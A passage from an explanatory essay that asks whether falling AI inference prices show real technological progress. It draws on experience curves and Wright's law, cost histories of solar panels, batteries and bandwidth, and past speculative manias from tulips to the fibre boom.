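# Falling prices for AI performance and experience curves as evidence of real technological progress

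## What is an experience curve, and why would falling prices be a sign of real progress?

The price of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to perform at a given level has fallen steeply since 2021. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", a fall of 90 percent a year. He compared this with Moore's law, the long run of improvement in computer chips, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. That is about 1.6-fold a year, equivalent to a 37 percent annual fall in cost. As an example of falling AI prices, he wrote that the price of processing a piece of text fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over some fifteen months, that is around 55-fold a year (98 percent), faster than his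 general rate.

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, argued that a rapid fall in the cost of some underlying commodity drives each technology cycle. That commodity was computing power for the personal computer and network bandwidth for the dotcom boom, and it is now the output of AI models. He took its falling cost as a sign that AI would go on producing major advances "for quite a while". Appenzeller works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in the industry, but the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, was just as struck that models were getting "smarter and cheaper" at once. If they are right, the AI boom rests on more than enthusiasm. The opposing worry is that the boom is a mania, in which asset prices rise far beyond what later earnings justify.

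### Cost, price and the units of AI

Unit cost is what a supplier spends to provide one unit of a product. Price is what the buyer pays for it, and the margin is the share of the price left after unit cost. Suppose a company spends 40 cents to answer a batch of questions and charges $1, a margin of 60 percent. If a rival appears and the company cuts its price to 50 cents, its customers pay half as much and its margin shrinks to 20 percent, but answering the questions still takes the same resources. At a price of 30 cents, the company would lose 10 cents on every batch, a margin of minus 33 percent.

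AI companies mostly sell inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, and the falling prices discussed here are inference prices. Training, the long computation that produces the model, is a one-off expense that a developer can spread over all later use, whereas inference costs recur with every request. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, discussed this difference in February 2026.

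Suppliers charge for inference by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. Appenzeller estimates that the average word is one to two tokens. Suppliers list prices in dollars per million tokens, often with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model returns. But a token from a weak model is hardly the same good as a token from a strong one, so price comparisons across years have to hold performance constant. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. Researchers can choose a score on it and, at each date, find the price of the cheapest model on sale that reaches that score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call this price at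 fixed performance the "price of thought".

Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date, and their developers usually keep the parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so any company with suitable chips can host the model and compete on price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect competition to keep the price of open-weight models close to the cost of the computing they use. Their prices are therefore a better guide to unit cost than the price of a model that only one company can offer. Open-weight models were also less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

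Studies report how fast prices fall either as an annual factor, which is how many times cheaper something becomes in a year, or as a percentage, which is 1 minus 1 divided by that factor. Percentages make fast declines look similar, because a 10-fold fall is 90 percent and a 100-fold fall is 99 percent. Recent estimates for AI range from about 1.7-fold a year (40 percent) in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) to 13-fold (92 percent) in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

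### Wright's law

The idea that costs fall in a regular way as total production grows comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Paul Wright reported that each doubling in the total number of aircraft built cut the labour needed to build each new one by about 20 percent. In the 1960s Bruce Henderson of the Boston Consulting Group studied overall costs in the same way and proposed the name "experience curve".

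An experience curve is the relation between a product's unit cost and the total quantity ever made of it. Wright's law is a more specific claim, that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of that total. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) draws the same line, reserving Wright's name for the hypothesis that the curve has one particular shape, a power law:

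C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, C(x) is the cost of the xth unit, C(1) is the cost of the first, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and it does so whether x was ten or ten million. The percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, which is the learning rate, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Taking logarithms turns the formula into log C(x) = log C(1) − b · log x, a straight line with slope −b, so researchers plot these curves with both axes on logarithmic scales and look for a line.

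With a learning rate of 20 percent, roughly the figure that Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives for solar panels, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. After ten doublings, at unit 1,024, the cost is $100 × 0.8^10, or a little under $11.

The first of those doublings took one extra unit and the tenth took 512. Each equal percentage cut in cost requires a larger addition to output than the last, so a new product's cost can fall quickly while a mature product's cost, at the same learning rate, hardly changes. At this rate, cumulative output must grow nearly 1,300-fold for costs to fall to a tenth of their starting level.

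Moore's law has no output in it at all. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. If the price of the chip stays put, the cost per transistor then falls about 1.4-fold a year (29 percent). Economists and engineers have since widened the idea into a general time trend, a cost decline at a constant percentage per year whatever the quantity produced:

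C(t) = C(0) · e^(−mt)

where t is time in years and m sets the pace. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted a version of this to 53 technologies, each with its own rate. Altman's 10-fold a year is a claim of the same type, since it depends on the date and on nothing else.

Wright's law and a time trend can be impossible to tell apart. If cumulative output doubles every year and the learning rate is 20 percent, cost falls 20 percent a year (1.25-fold), and a time trend of 20 percent a year fits the record equally well. In general, if cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes a time trend with m equal to b times g. The two can be told apart only when that growth rate changes. If the next doubling takes five years, the annual fall drops to about 4 percent (1.05-fold) under Wright's law but stays at 20 percent under the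 time trend.

Such changes of pace are rare. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. For a series of past dates, they forecast later costs using only earlier data, then measured the errors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the time trend was nearly as accurate. In almost every case, cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found much the same with 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

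It is also hard to show that experience lowers costs. People who make more of a thing find better ways of making it, but cheaper goods also sell in larger numbers, so lower costs may be what raises output. Our World in Data points to research on the Second World War, when military need rather than low prices drove demand for weapons. Prices fell as production surged, and the decline slowed after the war. This is decent evidence that experience explains part of the fall in prices. Lafond and colleagues list economies of scale, research spending and input prices as other possible causes. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) shows mathematically that three distinct mechanisms generate learning curves of identical shape, so the shape of a curve is not enough to identify its cause.

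This gap is serious for a forecaster but matters less to someone trying to judge whether a boom reflects real progress, because a manufacturer's costs have fallen whether the cause was a bigger factory or engineers learning on the job.

### From falling cost to real progress

The case for treating cheaper AI as evidence of substance has four steps.

1. Excitement can raise the price of an asset, such as a share or a plot of land, because buyers will pay more if they expect to sell for more.
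2. Excitement cannot by itself reduce the chips, electricity and labour needed to supply the same service.
3. So if the unit cost of an unchanged service falls a long way and keeps falling, the way of supplying it has probably improved.
4. AI at fixed performance has become much cheaper year after year. If its price has tracked its unit cost, the technology has improved, and there is more to the boom than excitement.

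Step 3 says "probably" because unit cost can fall even if suppliers haven't changed how they work. Electricity may get cheaper, or a glut of chips may lower their price. But these savings are limited. An input that makes up a third of unit cost can lower it by a third at most, even if the input becomes free. A supplier whose unit cost falls to a tenth, and then to a tenth of that, has almost certainly changed how it works or buys from someone who has. The argument therefore depends on a large and sustained fall, and a single year of falling costs adds little support.

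Step 2 holds only with the words "by itself" in it, because investor excitement can lower costs indirectly. Excited investors fund companies, which spend the money on equipment, research and higher production. If Wright's law holds and experience is what lowers unit costs, the extra production will lower them. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Sinclair and co-authors, who argued that experience matters because it leads firms to expect more future production, which gives them a reason to invest in research. A boom can therefore help produce the cost decline that its defenders then cite. The decline is still real, but falling costs and overexcited investors are not rival explanations.

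The argument is therefore useful for judging whether a technology is improving, but much less useful for judging whether an investment in it is overpriced. In his essay, Altman also saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future", but he based this on a different observation, that the social and economic value of rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. A fall in cost, even 10-fold a year, does not establish that value grows this way.

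The argument may fail in three ways. First, prices can fall without costs falling, and Appenzeller listed thinner profit margins among the reasons that AI prices had come down. Second, the unit may be badly chosen. Nagy and colleagues warned that even a transistor today may perform quite differently from one made decades ago. Third, real progress can happen during a speculative mania. Bandwidth, one of Appenzeller's examples of a falling cost behind a technology cycle, kept getting cheaper throughout the dotcom boom, which ended in a crash.

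## How regular were the cost declines in solar panels, batteries and bandwidth?

The price of solar modules fell on average by about 12 percent a year (1.14-fold) over more than four decades, and the price of lithium-ion cells by about 13 percent a year (1.15-fold) over nearly three decades. The wholesale price of internet capacity fell faster, by more than a third a year between 1998 and 2010. Prices stalled or rose in some years, so the declines were less regular than these averages suggest. The experience curve that researchers fitted to these prices was originally based on limited data, from fewer than 200 aircraft.

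### Wright's aircraft

In 1936, Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study on estimating the cost of the Nth aeroplane in a production run. He plotted cost against N on logarithmic scales, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that N stayed below 150 in one of Wright's cases and below 40 in the other. The straight line was a convenience for calculation. People gave it more weight later, when it also fitted records from shipbuilding, machine tools, speciality chemicals and semiconductors.

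*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied the manufacture of a fixed design and left aside the gains from replacing one design with a better one. Solar panels, batteries and network equipment all changed design many times, so their cost curves reflect both better manufacturing and better products. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve, and only one of his three explanations for it clearly involved organisational learning. The other two fit ordinary economies of scale equally well.

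Mishina's own case, the B-17 bomber, shows why the difference matters. Boeing built almost all of its 6,981 B-17s at one plant in Seattle. Each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944, a fall of 89 percent in under three years, or about 53 percent (2.15-fold) a year. A standard regression on these figures gives a learning rate of 28 percent. But when Boeing cut production back, the hours rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944, which Wright's law cannot explain because cumulative output was still growing. The price per aircraft fell only 40 percent, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials made up most of the cost.

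Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found a similar problem in the records of a commercial aircraft maker, whose unit costs did not simply fall as its total output rose. A model in which experience fades over time fitted the data much better, and only some of the firm's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

### A contest between six formulas

Data from a few aircraft plants cannot show whether costs fall regularly across the economy. Nagy and colleagues ran the first large test, comparing 62 technologies. They used every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. The longest series covered 39 years. The products included chemicals, electronic hardware and energy technologies, and a few outside these groups, such as beer.

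One of the six formulas was a time trend, and two were versions of Wright's law, with and without a one-year lag. A fourth, from an engineer named Goddard, used annual instead of cumulative output, on the theory that costs fall because factories get bigger. The last two each combined Wright's law with another formula, one with the time trend and the other with Goddard's.

The hybrid of Wright's law and the time trend fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it. Among the other five formulas, Goddard's did worst over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience has some predictive value beyond that of the industry's current size. Over long horizons, the time trend did slightly worse than Wright's law, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.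 Lafond and colleagues also found, across their 51 products, that when either Wright's law or the time trend predicted costs that were too high or too low, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

So forecast accuracy depends far more on the product than on the law used to forecast it. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable products. The costs of information technologies fell faster than the rest, but Nagy and colleagues found nothing special about the shape of the decline.

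### Solar modules

In 1976 a solar module cost $106 per watt, in 2019 dollars, and the world had installed about 0.3 megawatts of capacity in total. By 2019 the price was $0.38 and the total was 578,553 megawatts, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. The price had fallen 279-fold while cumulative capacity had doubled almost 21 times. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) put the 2023 price at about $0.26 per watt, in 2020 dollars.

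The learning rate is less certain than the price. Joining the first and last points gives a rate of nearly 24 percent, while the usual figure is 20 percent. At 20 percent, 21 doublings would have brought the 2019 price down only to about $1. A line fitted through all the years need not pass through either endpoint, and the early totals are so small that modest errors in them change the estimated rate. *A review of learning rates for electricity supply technologies* (Rubin et al., 2015) reports published estimates for solar ranging from 10 to 47 percent, with an average of 23 percent.

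Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, with breaks at 2004 and 2010, and its later years use benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. The series covers only the panel, not installation. These limitations don't cast doubt on a 279-fold fall in price, but they are a reason to distrust a learning rate quoted to the nearest percentage point.

The longest interruption came in the mid-2000s. Solar cells and computer chips both need highly purified silicon, and demand for panels grew faster than silicon plants could supply. The spot price of purified silicon rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008, and module prices stopped falling for several years. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, recorded a cost increase that they said industry experts expected to be short-lived. It was, and module prices dropped steeply after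 new silicon plants opened.

The price of one input made short-term trends in solar panel costs misleading. Viewed in isolation, progress seemed to be over from 2004 to 2008 and to be accelerating in the next five years.

The decline in solar costs may now be slowing. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) find in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a review from the International Renewable Energy Agency, that the costs of solar and onshore wind power have started to stabilise after more than a decade of steep falls. They expect smaller declines to 2035. Wright's law predicts this kind of slowdown as an industry matures.

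### Lithium-ion cells

*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) combines many partial price records into a single series. In that series, the price per kilowatt-hour of storage fell about 97 percent, from roughly $7,500 for the first commercial cells in 1991 to about $181 in 2018, both in 2018 dollars. Between 1992 and 2016, the learning rate was 20 percent for all cells together and 24 percent for cylindrical ones.

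These figures account only for the energy a cell stores. Buyers of phones and cars also care how much space the cell takes up, and cells became far more compact over the same years. When Ziegler and Trancik included energy density in the unit, the annual fall was 17 percent rather than 13 percent (1.20-fold rather than 1.15-fold), and the learning rate for all cells was 27 percent rather than 20 percent.

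In 2022, as lithium and nickel became more expensive, the average price of a battery pack rose by about 7 percent, the first increase since BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, began its annual survey in 2010. By 2024 the average had fallen to $115 per kilowatt-hour, well below its earlier low.

The cost of complete grid storage systems, including power electronics and installation, has followed a similar path. Saur Energy's *India sees 91% drop in utility-scale solar LCOE since 2010* cites Renewable Energy Agency figures of $2,571 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $192 in 2024. Dardour and colleagues give about $140 for 2025, a drop of close to 30 percent in one year.

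### Bandwidth

A small network gets access to the rest of the internet by paying a larger one to carry its traffic, a service called transit. Transit is usually priced by the month for each megabit per second of capacity. William Norton, a specialist in the links between networks, collected prices from operators and published them under the name DrPeering. His figures fall from about $1,200 in 1998 to $120 in 2003 and about $5 in 2010.

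Bandwidth prices fell at nearly the same pace before and after the dotcom crash, by a factor of about 1.58 a year (37 percent), but the fall in individual years ranged from about 17 percent to more than 50 percent. Norton's prices came from an informal survey, and large customers got better terms than small ones, so the yearly changes are less reliable than the long trend. The data also show prices rather than costs, and investors who lost money on fibre-optic networks paid for part of the decline.

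Norton's series shows how prices changed over time, but it can't be used to estimate a learning rate because he had no matching record of cumulative output. It is also unclear how to measure that output, since the fibre in the ground, the capacity that operators switched on and the traffic that customers sent grew at very different speeds. Broader research on telecommunications has also mostly tracked progress over time. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015), for example, uses yearly rates of improvement in 28 fields, including optical and wireless communication. Bandwidth is therefore good evidence that a price can fall quickly for a long time, but it does little to support Wright's law.

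| Product | Period | First and last price | Average yearly fall | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, per watt | 1976–2019 | $106 to $0.38 | 1.14-fold (12%) | about 20% |
| Lithium-ion cells, per kWh | 1991–2018 | $7,500 to $181 | 1.15-fold (13%) | about 20% |
| Grid battery systems, per kWh | 2010–2025 | $2,571 to $140 | 1.21-fold (18%) | none given |
| Internet transit, per Mbit/s a month | 1998–2010 | $1,200 to $5 | 1.58-fold (37%) | none given |

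### What made panels and batteries cheaper

Prices alone do little to explain why solar modules became cheaper, so Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, modelled the factors that determine a module's cost. Their equation divided the cost of making a panel by the power it delivers, with separate terms for factors such as the amount and price of silicon, the efficiency of the cells, the size of the factory and the share of output free of defects. They then calculated how much each term contributed to the change in cost per watt between 1980 and 2012. Efficiency contributed most, at almost a quarter of the decline. Higher efficiency lowers the cost per watt because a panel produces more power from the same sunlight, so its other costs are divided among more watts.

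They then had to use more judgement to sort the improvements by cause. They credited research with improvements that needed a laboratory or special factory trials, economies of scale with those that came from larger plants, and learning by doing with those that came from routine, repeated manufacturing. Research, public and private, was the most important cause over the whole period. Economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001, and learning by doing contributed less than either.

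Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same method to batteries in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*. Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, research and development accounted for more than half of the fall in cost, mostly through chemistry and materials science. Economies of scale were the second-largest contributor.

The word "experience" is therefore misleading for both products. Workers and managers did get better with practice, but cumulative output is mostly a proxy for research and larger factories. That output may still have been necessary. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) cites evidence that solar firms paid for research with revenue from selling modules, in which case sales lowered costs by funding research. Benson and Magee's patent data are also consistent with a large role for research. Fields with more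 important and more recent patents improved faster, and the best patent measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement.

### Experience or the passage of time?

Breaking a cost into parts shows where the savings arose, but leaves open whether they would have come anyway, with or without the extra production. The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly an experience curve can mislead on this. In his model, unit cost depends on both cumulative output Z and time t:

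c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

Here b is the true effect of experience and a is the pace of progress from outside the industry. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it also responds to price with elasticity ε, so that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by ε percent. If output grows exponentially, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative output will measure a slope of

(a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)

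Suppose experience has no effect on costs, so b is zero. Costs fall 5 percent a year because of outside progress, demand grows 15 percent a year by itself, and ε is 1. The measured slope is then 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, which implies an entirely spurious learning rate of 16 percent.

To avoid this problem, a researcher needs a period when something other than price drove production and output did not grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in the Second World War, when military need drove demand. American weapons production surged and then fell back, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate over time. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943, four months after production began, and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept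 falling.

The researchers assembled three sets of records, from factory archives, a formerly classified munitions handbook and the War Department's contract prices. For each set, they estimated the effect of experience alone, then added a time trend to see how much of the decline it explained instead.

| Wartime records | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
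|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 parts of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. The balance depends on how much of each product the factories are assumed to have made before the war, but no plausible assumption raises the trend's share above about 70 percent. The contract prices are the weakest of the three. When the researchers allowed each part of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on those prices disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

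The experiment was about as clean as economic history offers, but it is a limited guide to modern products. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, as Wright's had, whereas today's experience curves usually cover many designs. The study also cannot separate the effects of practice on the factory floor from those of research that grew alongside production. It does establish that extra production lowered costs, and that a simple experience curve overstates this effect.

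### Where costs did not fall

Construction costs rose over the course of France's nuclear programme, which built 58 reactors of one basic type. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, reconstructed each reactor's cost from public records and found that the cost per unit of capacity increased substantially after inflation, which he called "negative learning". The programme had as good a reason as any large construction programme to follow Wright's law, because it had standardised designs, a single state-owned customer and stable regulation.

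Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used figures that France's national audit office had released in 2012 and found that costs had risen, but less than earlier studies reported. Costs fell when builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type, but moving to larger models raised them again. Atouife and Jenkins describe rising nuclear costs as a worldwide pattern, but cite South Korea as evidence that a country can learn to build reactors more cheaply.

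Wind power has the same difficulty in a milder form. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of the turbine from a wind farm's other costs, including foundations, wiring, permits and installation. Turbines became about 4 percent cheaper a year (1.04-fold) from 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Turbines got cheaper partly because they got bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels stayed about the same size, and the cost of installing them fell 12 percent a year (1.14-fold), as fast as the cost of the panels. A product can therefore have a steep experience curve for one component and a flat one for another, whose share of the total cost then grows.

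Sometimes unit cost rises because the product improves. Lafond and colleagues cite work on Indian firms which found that sectors with heavy research spending tended to have negative learning rates, perhaps because the money went into quality. Manufacturers can also have little left to learn about making an old product. In the wartime contract data, prices rose for the supplies the Quartermaster bought, which were clothing and other common goods that factories had made in quantity for years.

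Cases like these are probably underrepresented in the literature, because a product whose cost never falls tends to find few buyers, and few people compile decades of statistics on such a product. Nagy and colleagues say they chose technologies based on what data were available, and their ten-year minimum excluded anything that failed quickly. Their 62 series are a fair sample of products that lasted rather than of all the products that once looked promising.

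The wartime munitions handbook is less biased toward products that got cheaper, because its companion register was meant to cover everything the armed forces bought. Across its 523 products, the learning rate was 7 percent without adjusting for a time trend, about a third of the rate for solar modules. The war was short and many of the goods were already familiar, so this figure is not an estimate of the typical learning rate for a new technology, but it is a reason not to treat 20 percent as normal.

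### What a lasting decline looked like

Solar power has the longest record. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, or 1.15-fold (13 percent) a year, and another 10 times cheaper after 2006, at only a slightly slower pace. The main customers changed from space agencies to households and power companies, and the centre of manufacturing moved from the United States to Japan, Germany and then China. Because the decline continued through these changes, it is hard to attribute to one company's pricing or one government's subsidies, although subsidies and sales below cost certainly affected prices in some of those years.

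The number of producers also matters because producers can learn from one another. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that when a country's installation costs for solar or wind were unusually high or low, they moved back towards the world average over about five to seven years, which suggests that know-how spread between countries. Atouife and Jenkins describe a similar exchange between Western and Chinese solar firms in the early 2000s, before the Chinese firms took the lead.

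How much China contributed depends on how it is measured. Baumgärtner and Farmer credit it with only 0.05 percent of the total fall since 1957, but they measure dollars saved, and nearly all the dollar savings came when panels were still very expensive. They also report that Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as those in protected markets such as Japan. On the logarithmic scale of an experience curve, that six-fold reduction is about a fifth of the 10,000-fold decline, which is a large share for one country but leaves most of the decline to others.

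The declines were uneven. Solar prices stalled for several years, battery prices rose in 2022, and internet transit prices fell three times as fast in some years as in others. The decline resumed in all three cases, and the interruptions in solar and batteries could be traced to the price of a raw material. A run of three or four good or bad years would have been weak evidence of the long-term trend in any of these industries.

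The most useful evidence of technological progress came from outside the price data. Solar cells converted a larger share of sunlight into electricity, batteries stored more energy in the same volume, and network engineers sent many colours of light down a fibre that had once carried only one. Engineers can measure these gains without knowing the price, and sellers cannot produce them by cutting their margins.

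## What happened to prices and unit costs in past manias?

The price of bandwidth kept falling through the dotcom boom and the crash that followed, while many investors in the networks lost everything. Both could happen because the price of an asset is different from the unit cost of the service behind it, though people often confuse the two. The price of an asset, such as a share, a house, a tulip bulb or a coin, depends on what buyers expect it to earn or fetch later. The unit cost is the cost of providing one unit of the service, such as moving a passenger one mile or housing a family for a month. In the AI boom, the assets are mostly shares in developers and chipmakers, and the service is inference.

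Asset prices soar in every mania, but unit costs have fallen in only some of them. For comparison, the right-hand column of this table gives two cases without a mania.

| | Asset price soared | Asset price did not soar |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost fell | British railways, 1840s: shares doubled, then lost about two thirds; travel went from 2–3 pence a mile by coach to a penny by train. Fibre-optic networks, 1996–2002: WorldCom shares went above $60, then below $1; a Los Angeles–New York link went from $1.8 million a year to $194,000 | Internet transit, 2003–2010: the price fell from $120 to $5, or 1.57-fold (36%) a year, with no new mania in telecom shares |
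| Unit cost did not fall | Dutch tulips, 1636–37: a common bulb rose 26-fold in about a month. US housing, 2000–2006: house prices rose about 85%, rents about 25%. Digital collectibles, 2021: one sold for $2.9 million and drew a top bid of about $280 a year later | French nuclear reactors: construction cost per unit of capacity rose over a programme of 58 reactors |

### Tulips, houses and digital collectibles

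Growers multiply tulips mainly from buds that form on the parent bulb. A stock of healthy bulbs can grow by at most 100 to 150 percent a year (Garber 1989, *Tulipmania*), and the prized striped varieties carried a virus that made them multiply more slowly. None of this changed in the winter of 1636–37, when the price of half a pound of a common variety, the Witte Croonen, rose from 64 guilders in January to 1,668 on 5 February. The bulbs had been in the ground since September, so sellers could not deliver them or grow more. The market collapsed within days, at about the time the bulbs sprouted and growers could first see the coming supply. In 1642 the same half-pound sold for 37.5 guilders.

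Garber argues that most of the tulip episode was not a mania. A new and beautiful variety always started out expensive and became cheaper as it multiplied. In the eighteenth century, when there was no mania, rare tulips lost an average of 28.5 percent of their price each year (a 1.40-fold fall). Three costly varieties from 1637 lost 32 percent a year from the peak (a 1.47-fold fall), which implies a crash of at most 16 percent. Garber thinks only the last month of trading in common bulbs might have been a bubble. Those traders met in taverns, put down no deposits and had some reason to expect that the courts would not enforce their contracts.

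His figures also show that prices can fall quickly without technological progress. Rare tulips got cheaper more than twice as fast as solar modules later did, but only because scarce varieties became common, and growing a bulb still took as much land and labour as before.

The historian Anne Goldgar, who searched the Dutch archives, describes an even smaller episode. In *Tulip mania*, an article in The Conversation, she reports finding only 37 people whose spending on bulbs exceeded 300 guilders, about a year's wage for a master craftsman. She found no one whom tulips had bankrupted. Most losses existed only on paper, because buyers owed nothing until the bulbs came out of the ground. In her book *Tulipmania*, she still accepts that there was a speculative bubble. The two accounts differ over how foolish the buyers were, but neither reports a fall in the cost of growing tulips.

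During the American housing boom, the Case-Shiller national index of house prices rose about 85 percent from January 2000 to its peak in 2006, then fell about 27 percent by early 2012. Rents, which are closer to the price of the service a house provides, rose by only about a quarter during the boom. Builders had not found a cheaper way to build. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that productivity in American construction had been declining for decades.

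Digital collectibles had almost no unit cost to reduce. The NFTs that people bought in 2021 were certificates of ownership on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They usually pointed to images that anyone could copy for free. In March 2021 the entrepreneur Sina Estavi paid $2.9 million for an NFT linked to the first Twitter post. He offered it for $48 million a year later, and the highest bid when the auction closed was about $280. The fee for recording a sale on Ethereum, the blockchain most sellers used, rose during the boom because users were competing for limited space.

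### Two railway manias

An outside seat on a British stagecoach cost about 2 to 3 pence a mile. From 1844, the law required railways to run at least one train a day at a fare of a penny a mile. These are fares rather than unit costs, but a locomotive pulling a few hundred people clearly needed less labour per passenger than a coach that carried a dozen and changed horses about every ten miles.

Railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias, argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that investors should have known better, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand for the new lines. Not all economic historians accept this, since dividends, growth and risk can statistically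 account for railway share prices throughout the period. The scale of construction is less disputed. Odlyzko puts total spending at the equivalent of $4 to $5 trillion in today's American economy, and in 1847 the construction workforce was about twice the size of the British Army.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the railway boom of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors, with investment comparable to about $2 trillion today. Trains were cheaper to run than coaches in both the 1830s and the 1840s, so the fall in unit cost cannot explain why shareholders made money in the first decade and lost it in the second. The routes explain more of the difference, because the earlier companies had taken many of the best ones, such as London to Birmingham, and much of what remained served smaller towns or competed with existing lines.

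*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) reports that Odlyzko and the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner were less positive about the railway mania of the 1840s than the story people often tell, in which some investors lost heavily but Britain got its railways and a good bargain overall. The resulting network was inefficient, although Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced something worse, because the planners would have shared the mistaken ideas of the time.

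### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s, so many companies were digging trenches for optical cable in Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium. A telecom consultant told Gerena, in *Beyond the Turmoil*, that each company was laying fibre next to what another had laid a month before. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and traces it to changes in technology and regulation that made the market very hard to forecast. Companies worldwide spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre, of which only 5 percent was in use, according to New York Times figures cited by The American Prospect.

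The 5 percent figure makes the waste look worse than it was. Digging is the expensive part, so a company with an open trench will put in many more strands than it needs at first. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that American companies did not build too many physical networks. It found evidence of excess only in the swaps and leases that let companies use one another's cables.

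Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that American long-distance companies increased their miles of fibre about 5-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, better optical equipment raised the capacity of each strand 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about 4-fold.

His breakdown of the traffic shows where the figure of 4 comes from. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Private lines and other data services for businesses took up 45 percent and were growing 40 percent a year, and voice calls took up the other 45 percent and were growing 10 percent a year. If those rates held for four years, total demand would be

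0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

times its starting level.

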